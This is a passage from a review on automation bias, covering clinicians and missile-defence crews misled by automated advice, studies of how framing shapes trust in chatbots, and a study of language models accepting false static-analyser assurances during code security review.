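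Other comparisons suggest that experience does give some protection. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who also trusted AI less. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that wrong estimates of cancer risk made early-stage radiology residents markedly less accurate, while advanced residents' performance was stable.

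An experienced doctor can form a better independent opinion to compare with the advice, and has more confidence to stand by that opinion. But this helps only if the image clearly contradicts the advice. Pathologists often disagree about the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, and two neighbouring BI-RADS categories may both seem defensible. An expert who would have accepted anything from 20% to 40% has no reason to suspect that a suggestion of 35% is wrong.

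Experience also cannot help doctors assess what they do not look at. In an eye-tracking study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they looked at these cancers less often and for less time. At least some of these omission errors seem to come from failing to check rather than from seeing the cancer and siding with the AI.

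Relying on AI might also weaken the expertise needed to catch its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose hospitals introduced AI for detecting growths in the bowel. In the three months before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months after, that rate fell to 22.4%. The patients or other circumstances may have changed too, so this is only an early sign that such a loss is possible.

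### How often the advice is wrong

The AI in the mammography experiment was wrong in 30% of the main cases, the same rate as in Goddard's prescribing experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Researchers include so many errors because, at a realistic rate, each radiologist would have to read a huge number of mammograms to see a dozen wrong suggestions.

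If eight in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer and an AI misses one cancer in five, a radiologist would encounter a cancer the AI had missed only about once in 600 mammograms. The experiment probably exaggerates how many patients wrong advice would harm in such a programme. But it may understate how readily radiologists would follow any one wrong suggestion, because in practice that suggestion could come after hundreds of correct ones instead of ten. However, radiologists also have more reason to be careful with real patients.

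Screening with AI can work well. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

Some systems in clinical use are less accurate, though. The same review describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. The program missed two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Error rates as high as those in the experiments are therefore possible in practice, especially when a hospital has not tested a system on its own patients.

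Bernstein and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how accurate an AI has to be to help overall. In the session where the AI's results would be kept and there were no boxes, correct results raised accuracy by about 9.5 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 33. At those rates, the AI would do more good than harm if it was wrong in fewer than 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 33) = 22% of cases. The AI in the study was wrong in 13%, so the radiologists made fewer errors with it than without it.

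That may be one reason experiments focused on wrong advice look alarming while most other studies favour AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found favourable results in 121, though usually on short-term measures of performance rather than patients' health. The 22% threshold also weights all errors equally, although missing a lung cancer usually does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan.

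## Patriot and Aegis missile defence: what an organisation teaches its operators to expect

The radiologists in these experiments received a few sentences about a new AI on the day they first used it, whereas soldiers who operate missile defences learn about their system over months, from manuals, drills and officers. This training frames the system much more strongly than a label does, but its effects are harder to study because the organisation that shapes the operators' trust also gives them their orders.

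### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, explains that Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to misidentify. Early studies, including his own, found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

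This changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for people to control each step. Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself", despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then cut crews' training and experience. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that official guidance had made automatic mode the default by 2002. The Army had come to trust automatic mode more because of its apparent success against missiles, but the mode also had to tell missiles from aircraft.

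### One minute over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed a symbol showing it coming straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen.

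The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors. One was firing doctrine and training, which taught crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. If the crew that fired had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

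The other factors included very broad criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile, and a fault in the Tornado's IFF that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The American inquiry found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

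It is debatable whether this was automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it bias if the crew had no contrary evidence to consult. The unanswered query seemed to confirm the symbol, and the crew could only have checked further by waiting, which could have been fatal if the missile had been real. Their decision to fire is consistent with complete trust in the computer, but also with simply doing what their training and rules required.

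### The order to get ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley says radar interference had created a false track, and the missile, finding no target there, homed in on the aircraft.

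The military's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a somewhat different account, in which two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile and the centre ordered the launch. The operators became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. If the same interference had misled both batteries, however, their agreement was weak evidence of a missile, as it is when a radiologist and an AI agree because both reacted to the same shadow on an X-ray.

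In the military's account, people believed a false report. In Hawley's account, the officer also forgot or did not know which mode the batteries were in. Distrusting the radar more might not have prevented that mistake, but understanding the automation better would have.

### Forty-one thousand flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight. But the board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust its software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a war with some 41,000 friendly flights.

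Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18% of the 11 targets it engaged. The 18% is closer to what a crew needs to know when a missile symbol appears on the screen. The true share of false symbols was even higher if crews rejected any others. Nobody could have calculated these figures in advance, but the Army could have taught crews that when real missiles are rare, even a rare error produces many of the alarms.

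In 2004, the general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer, soldiers still left the job before becoming proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests.

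### Aegis and the Iranian airliner

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, has automatic functions similar to Patriot's and can also fire without a human command. But Kahn and colleagues say the Navy's staffing, training and doctrine favour human decisions. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty. However, the manual also said that sailors must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came, so a crew following it might well have fired at the Tornado too.

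In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first Aegis ships, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and there had been warnings of an attack that weekend. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents this as a case of people rejecting a computer's output. According to the 2024 report, however, the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Greater trust in the computer would help a crew that had read the display and disbelieved it, but might not help one that had misread it under stress.

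A more recent Aegis accident looks much more like the Patriot ones. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, after mistaking them for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Both crew members of the downed aircraft ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on duty did not know the IFF system was not working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the system had been failing for weeks and that the strike group had done almost nothing about it.

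The Navy's investigation blamed the captain's decision to fire, but also found poor training and faulty equipment. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its strike group.

| Shootdown | System | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | Aegis | Crew contradicted correct information |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Patriot | Crew accepted a wrong classification |
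| US F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot | False track, then an order that let the system fire |
| US F/A-18, 2024 | Aegis | Crew misidentified the aircraft, with IFF not working |

### What the comparison can show

Two armed forces gave their operators different rules for using similar automation, and both shot down aircraft they should have protected. The technology therefore does not determine how much an organisation relies on it, and putting people in charge does not guarantee safety.

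Comparing Patriot with Aegis can't show which approach is safer. Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles over land, beneath a huge number of friendly flights, whereas Aegis protects ships at sea. The radars, software and threats differ too. We can learn little about error rates from so few accidents unless we also know how many aircraft each system tracked and in what conditions.

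The comparison also does not separate the effect of training from the effect of the systems' quality. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. That argument may be compatible with Hawley's account, since a confusing display makes bad training more dangerous. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train comparable crews differently and test them on the same simulator.

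Kahn and colleagues (2026) note that US Central Command reportedly used Maven, a targeting system that gets information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Press reports alleged over-reliance on AI in a strike on a school in Minab during that war, but the cause remains disputed.

### A sentence about testing

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, isolated one small part of what an army tells its operators. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds, in each of which they saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could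 change their answer.

The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was "still undergoing testing". The researchers assigned these descriptions at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised this rate by about 1.7 percentage points, and describing the human analyst that way had almost the same effect. Participants followed the human more when both advisers were well tested, but the AI more when both were still in testing, much as people did with expert and novice advisers in Madhavan and Wiegmann's experiment.

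The average effect is small, but the description mattered more to some people. Among those with perfect practice scores, about 20% switched for the well-tested AI and 16% for the other. The description also made more difference to people who already trusted AI. Other people's general opinion of AI seems to have outweighed what they read about this one.

The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" adviser was right only about half the time, like the other one. A one-sentence description was enough to change some people's reliance, but it is a far weaker influence than months of drills, and survey respondents were in no physical danger if they ignored the advice.

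### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn also asked participants how much they had heard about AI, how much they had used it and how well they understood it. They then estimated how often people at each level of experience and knowledge would change their answer after advice from the AI.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
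| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (using AI, programming) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI therefore relied on it more than those with none or a lot. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this view, beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but don't know where it fails. Knowledge of AI would then be a statistical moderator whose effect changes direction as knowledge increases.

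The right-hand column is less certain than the others. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on the combined 0-to-1 scale, so the top of the curve depends heavily on the shape of the statistical model. The researchers also fitted these curves only to rounds with AI advice, so people with a little background may have been more willing to take advice from any source, not just AI.

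Among people who did badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is a better sign of the value of knowledge than the overall rate of switching, because it suggests that those with more background were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more sceptical.

### Cadets and the general public

The 2026 paper repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compared them with 702 people from the original survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the survey group 9.0%.

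Like Goddard's 5%, these rates include rounds with correct advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The gap is probably wider among people whose first answer was right. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice (77% for cadets, 52% for the public), cadets who received wrong advice abandoned roughly a tenth of their right answers, and the public roughly a third.

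Cadets seemed no better at using correct advice. The researchers report that both groups rejected it in about 45% of rounds. But this figure appears to include people who already had the right answer and kept it, because the number of rounds analysed is about what one would expect if no rounds had been left out. Those people agreed with the AI, so the figure is a poor measure of aversion to its advice.

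Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including training in AI, explains why the cadets resisted wrong advice. The cadets did know more about AI, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for that, and background in AI did not predict errors. The cadets also took part three years later, in 2025, came from a selective academy and received course credit. Any of these could have made them more careful.

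The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made no significant difference to how often comparable members of the public changed theirs. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the description had matched the adviser's accuracy, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

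## Language models: reliance on systems built for no single task

Patriot crews knew what their system was for, though they may have misjudged how well it worked. A general chatbot has many uses, including drafting letters, explaining tax rules and suggesting diagnoses. A nurse might trust a program for reading heart traces because its makers built it for that job, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can't rely on that reasoning. Their initial trust must come from something else, such as the chatbot's maker, its writing style, the product it sits in, its success on other questions, or what they have heard about its character.

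### One chatbot, three introductions

In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an experiment in which 310 people talked to a mental-health chatbot and then rated it. Beforehand, some read that the chatbot was caring, some that it was manipulative, and some that it was a program with no motives. For part of the sample the chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early large language model, and for the rest it ran on a much simpler program with fixed rules, but it did not change with the description people had read.

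Most people believed the favourable introduction (88%) and the neutral one (79%), but only 44% of those told the chatbot was manipulative believed it. People who thought the chatbot cared about them found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

How the chatbot was introduced also affected the conversation. People who expected a caring chatbot wrote more warmly as they went on, and GPT-3 replied more warmly too, so the expectation seemed to come true. When people expected manipulation, the conversation became more negative. The effect was stronger with GPT-3 than with the simpler program. A sign on a television can change what viewers think of the news but not the news itself, whereas a chatbot's output depends on what the user types, so a user's belief about the chatbot can lead to replies that seem to confirm it.

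The researchers assigned the introductions at random and measured trust afterwards. But more than half of one group rejected what they had read, so comparing people who thought the chatbot was caring with those who did not is partly comparing different kinds of people. The experiment is about trust and tone rather than automation bias, because nobody had to act on wrong advice.

Other researchers have studied beliefs about AI as a placebo. In 2022 Thomas Kosch and colleagues had people solve word puzzles, some of them falsely believing that an AI was adapting the task to help them. Those people expected to do better. In a 2024 study by Agnes Kloft and colleagues, people read that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance at telling letters apart. There was no AI in this study either, but people expected it to help even when they had read that it would make them perform worse.

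These studies measured people's expectations of their own performance rather than their trust in a chatbot. But in both the 2023 and 2024 experiments, people did not readily accept an unfavourable description. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of AI, and a general warning does not easily change it. The over-critical description of the cruise control did lower drivers' initial trust, perhaps because it listed specific situations in which the system would fail.

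### What can stand in for a purpose

The same language model can answer questions in a public chat window and inside a hospital's records system. The hospital setting suggests that somebody chose the model for medical work and tested it there, which would give a doctor good reason to trust it more. But if the hospital merely switched on a feature that came with the software, the setting gives the doctor no such reason.

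A maker's reputation may rest on impressive results in mathematics or programming. Those results are weak evidence of how well its model answers questions about drug doses, but people do carry trust over from one task to another. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) suggest that news coverage and general attitudes to technology also incline people towards trust or suspicion before they first use a chatbot. They map possible influences but do not estimate how large any of them is.

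Readers find it hard to separate style from substance, because a person who explains a subject well often understands it. Writing quality is a sensible guide for judging people, but a language model can write equally well when it is right and when it is wrong.

*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists were most accurate when a language model explained its suggestion step by step. They were at greater risk of following wrong suggestions when the model gave a differential diagnosis, the list of competing possibilities that doctors themselves use. One possible explanation is that steps give readers something to check, while a familiar professional format makes the advice look as if a colleague had already checked it. But the two formats also contain different information, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of style. Researchers would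 have to keep the content the same and change only the polish of the writing to do that.

### Doctors with flawed advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, held in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual reference sources.

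Half of the physicians got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
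| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, although the groups received different advice in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

As in the mammography experiment, no group worked without AI, so the 28-point difference combines the harm from the errors with the help that one group missed. The trial shows that the quality of the advice made a large difference to trained physicians who were free to ignore it, but not that they would have done better without it.

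About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The others could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who consulted it was probably larger than the averages indicate. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial does not show whether the training helped.

The researchers varied the advice, not the physicians' trust, and their summary of the results mentions no measure of trust. The physicians may have followed the errors because they thought highly of ChatGPT, because they were short of time, or because the wrong diagnosis itself looked plausible.

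A second trial came closer to changing what physicians believed. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

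The group with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The lights are the more likely cause because they show which recommendations to doubt, while the benchmark figure, a form of framing, gives only overall accuracy. In McGuirl's experiment, too, a confidence figure for each piece of advice worked better than an overall one.

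The remedy can itself cause automation bias, because a physician may come to rely on a green light as the absence of a warning and would then miss any error that all three rating models also missed.

### Checking an AI's figures

Many people now review an AI's answers one by one, deciding whether to accept each. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct.

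The researchers wrote the figures by hand, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task. They also randomly varied three things: whether workers had to type in the right figure when they rejected one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether workers could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures and missed more errors, as we would expect if people avoid extra effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra typing therefore made people less willing to object, without making them less accurate overall. It would still do harm in a job where missing an error is much worse than rejecting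 a correct figure.

The workers' opinion of AI predicted their performance better than any of the three variations did. Beck and colleagues had asked 1,230 of them for that opinion a week earlier, in a survey that appeared unrelated. Those who thought well of AI and automation accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

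The evidence from Skitka's students and Goddard's doctors is weaker because the task may have shaped their answers. Here the researchers asked a week beforehand, which rules that out. This does not show that a favourable opinion caused the errors, because the researchers measured attitudes without manipulating them, and sceptics may also be more careful readers or know more about emissions. The researchers also asked about AI in general, whereas trust in Lee and See's sense is directed at a particular system.

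Three wrong figures in a row at the start did not change how the emissions workers treated later ones, whereas a single failure in the memory test clearly lowered trust. Feedback may explain the difference. Participants in the memory test learned after every trial whether the program had been right, but nobody told the emissions workers, so anyone who accepted the three wrong figures without noticing had no reason to trust the system less.

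### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people who consult AI often stop reasoning altogether. They call this cognitive surrender and define it as "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny". They tested the idea with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten.

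In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the others could consult an on-screen ChatGPT assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

People consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. They solved 46% of the puzzles when working alone, 71% when the assistant was set to give right answers, and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones.

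The 80% overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall from 46% to 32% does not have this problem, but it understates the effect on people who consulted the assistant, because it includes puzzles for which people didn't open the chat. If the assistant had no effect on those puzzles, the fall on the puzzles where people did consult it was about 14.3 ÷ 0.53 = 27 points (14.3 is the overall fall before rounding).

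These are commission errors in the terms used for other systems, and it isn't obvious that they need a new name. Shaw and Nave say surrender differs from automation bias because people who surrender not only make particular errors but also stop deliberating. But the experiments recorded people's answers and not their thoughts, so a person who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same as one who copied the answer without reading.

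People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the assistant. Here too, the researchers measured trust rather than manipulating it, and they did so after the puzzles. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, presumably because they could spot the errors.

A second experiment added a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle for some of the 485 participants. Time pressure made people less accurate but no more reliant on the assistant. They consulted it about as often as people without a limit and followed its wrong answers at almost the same rate (72% and 75%). The pathologists counting tumour cells did rely more on the AI under a countdown, but its estimate was already on their screen, whereas opening a chat and typing a question takes up some of the 30 seconds.

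In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed slightly more of the right advice, which is consistent with better judgement rather than general distrust.

| Puzzles answered correctly | Without the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
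|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The table shows no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from a wrong assistant. They improved accuracy in every column, including the one without any assistant, so people were trying harder in general. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy was about 12 points lower than when working alone in the unpaid group, and about 19 points lower in the paid group. This difference may be chance, because the figures without the assistant come from only one puzzle per person.

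The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. A bonus alone did not help the workers checking emissions figures, which suggests that feedback mattered more, although the tasks and payments were very different.

A simpler remedy is to make people pause. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, had 342 Chinese undergraduates answer reasoning questions. Two of the three groups then discussed each question with ChatGPT before giving a final answer. Students in one of these groups accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Students in the other, who completed a short reflection exercise between the chat and the final answer, accepted 39.7%. ChatGPT was about equally accurate in both groups.

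In Skitka's second experiment, showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect. Her students could ignore the word and keep steering, whereas Ren's had to complete the exercise before continuing. But an exercise at every question would be tedious in daily use, and people would probably start to click through it.

### Why experience teaches less

People who use adaptive cruise control eventually learn its limits, because it fails at the same bend each time and they have to brake. A chatbot's failures are spread over a very wide range of subjects, and many go unnoticed.

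Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time on everyday questions and 60% of the time on specialised ones. A user who asks 95 everyday questions and five specialised ones, and notices every error, will correctly estimate its overall accuracy at about 93%. But this estimate is 33 points too high for specialised questions. The five specialised questions produce 2 of the roughly 7 errors, and they may well be the questions that matter most to the user. The user would need a separate estimate for each kind of question, but five answers are too few to estimate the chatbot's accuracy on specialised ones.

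Lee and See's functional specificity also applies to language models, but users cannot see where a model's competence ends. A chatbot's maker can hardly list every subject on which it does badly, as a cruise control manual can list sharp bends. Two questions that look alike to the user may also differ greatly in difficulty for the model.

The answers themselves give people little help in spotting errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident in their answers to puzzles on which the assistant was wrong as in those on which it was right. The workers checking emissions figures spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones. They caught 82% of errors in which someone had apparently mistyped a digit, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% of those in which the figure came from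 the right place but broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. With so few tables, the particular table may matter as much as the type of error, but it makes sense that people would notice a visible mismatch more often than an error that only an understanding of the subject would expose.

A model can help by answering "I don't know", but models differ in how often they do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

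The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it differs from the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose one model knows the answers to 90% of a set of questions, guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest and declines the others. It is wrong on 6% of all the questions and about 6% of those it answers. A second model knows half the answers, guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest and declines the others. It is wrong on 5% of all the questions but about 9% of those it answers. A user who sees an answer would therefore have more reason to doubt it if it came from the second model, even though that model guesses less.

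How often a model guesses on questions it can't answer affects how much users can infer from a plain answer. Someone who has used a model that usually says when it can't answer learns that a plain answer is probably not a guess. If they then switch to a model that guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer, the same assumption will mislead them, even though the two chatbots look much the same on the screen.

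The system may also change while a person is learning about it. Fabes and colleagues point out that researchers developed the standard account of trust in automation for systems with bounded tasks and measurable outputs. Many chatbots remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user, so the system a person uses in the five-hundredth conversation differs from the one in the tenth. Companies also replace the underlying model, sometimes without telling anyone, so what a user has learned over a year may not be true of the current system.

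People are not good at judging unaided whether a system's accuracy has changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) ran three experiments with simulated image and text classifiers whose accuracy stayed constant. People who checked whether the system had found objects in pictures thought it was getting worse, while those who checked how it had sorted texts by topic thought it was getting better. The study didn't test chatbots, but judging a chatbot's answers is often closer to the text task, which left room for opinion about what the system should have paid attention to. If the same tendency holds, a user might come to trust an unchanged chatbot more over time just by using it.

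### When the user of the tool is a language model

Language models also receive advice from other programs. For example, software companies use language models to look for security flaws in code, aided by findings from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how the models treat these findings when some are false.

The researchers took pairs of functions (short units of a program) from open-source software written in C and C++. One version in each pair contained a known security flaw, and the other was the same function after programmers had fixed it. In a typical flaw, the program reads an item from a list without checking that the item's number is within the list's range. The model received the code and the analyser's notes in its instructions and had to decide whether each function was vulnerable or safe.

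Some notes were true. Others were false assurances, which stated that a missing check was present and cited a line of code for it. A third set were false alarms, which stated that the repaired version lacked a check it actually had. Reading the function was enough to detect either kind of false note. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so that the models had notes in every case and only the notes' truth differed.

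The model deepseek-chat found 64% of the vulnerable functions when given false assurances, compared with 75% when given true notes. It correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions when given false alarms, compared with 67% when given true notes. When a note raised an alarm, the model typically went to the line in question, found the check and dismissed the note, but it more often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on. Its answers disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

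Accuracy alone can hide this pattern. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable will find most flaws whatever the notes contain, and a false alarm cannot push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each type of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

shift from assurances = share judged safe with false assurances − share judged safe with true notes

shift from alarms = share judged vulnerable with false alarms − share judged vulnerable with true notes.

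If a model followed assurances and alarms equally, the two shifts would be the same. Across seven models not used to develop the measure, assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 0.11, while alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The difference, 0.16 after rounding, was positive for six of the seven models. False assurances significantly reduced flaw detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's eleven model configurations.

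False assurances may be harder to disprove than false alarms, because it is easier to find a check that exists than to establish that there is none. To test this, the researchers gave deepseek-chat the notes in a separate step and asked it only to compare each claim with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could therefore detect most false assurances, but did not do so while judging the function. Difficulty still seems to play some part, since among 57 pairs with both types of note, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 repaired functions but every false assurance in only 36 vulnerable ones.

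### Changing how the tool presents its findings

Liu and Gao then tried to make the models more careful by presenting the notes differently. The most promising change was to reword each assurance as something to verify, so that it read as the tool's report rather than as fact. Printing the cited line of code beside each note had no effect on how the models treated false assurances, even though the line plainly did not contain the check.

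| Change, tested on deepseek-chat | Flaws found despite false assurances, first set | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| Assurances reworded as claims to verify | 64% → 82% | 38% → 45% (not significant) |
| Each claim checked in a separate step, with refuted claims listed | 59% → 72% | 54% → 66% |

The rewording appeared to work very well on the functions the researchers had used to choose it, but it mostly failed on new ones. This often happens when researchers try several remedies and keep the best, because the best result is usually due partly to luck. The separate checking step still worked on new functions. With a second model, qwen-plus, the step raised detection only from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

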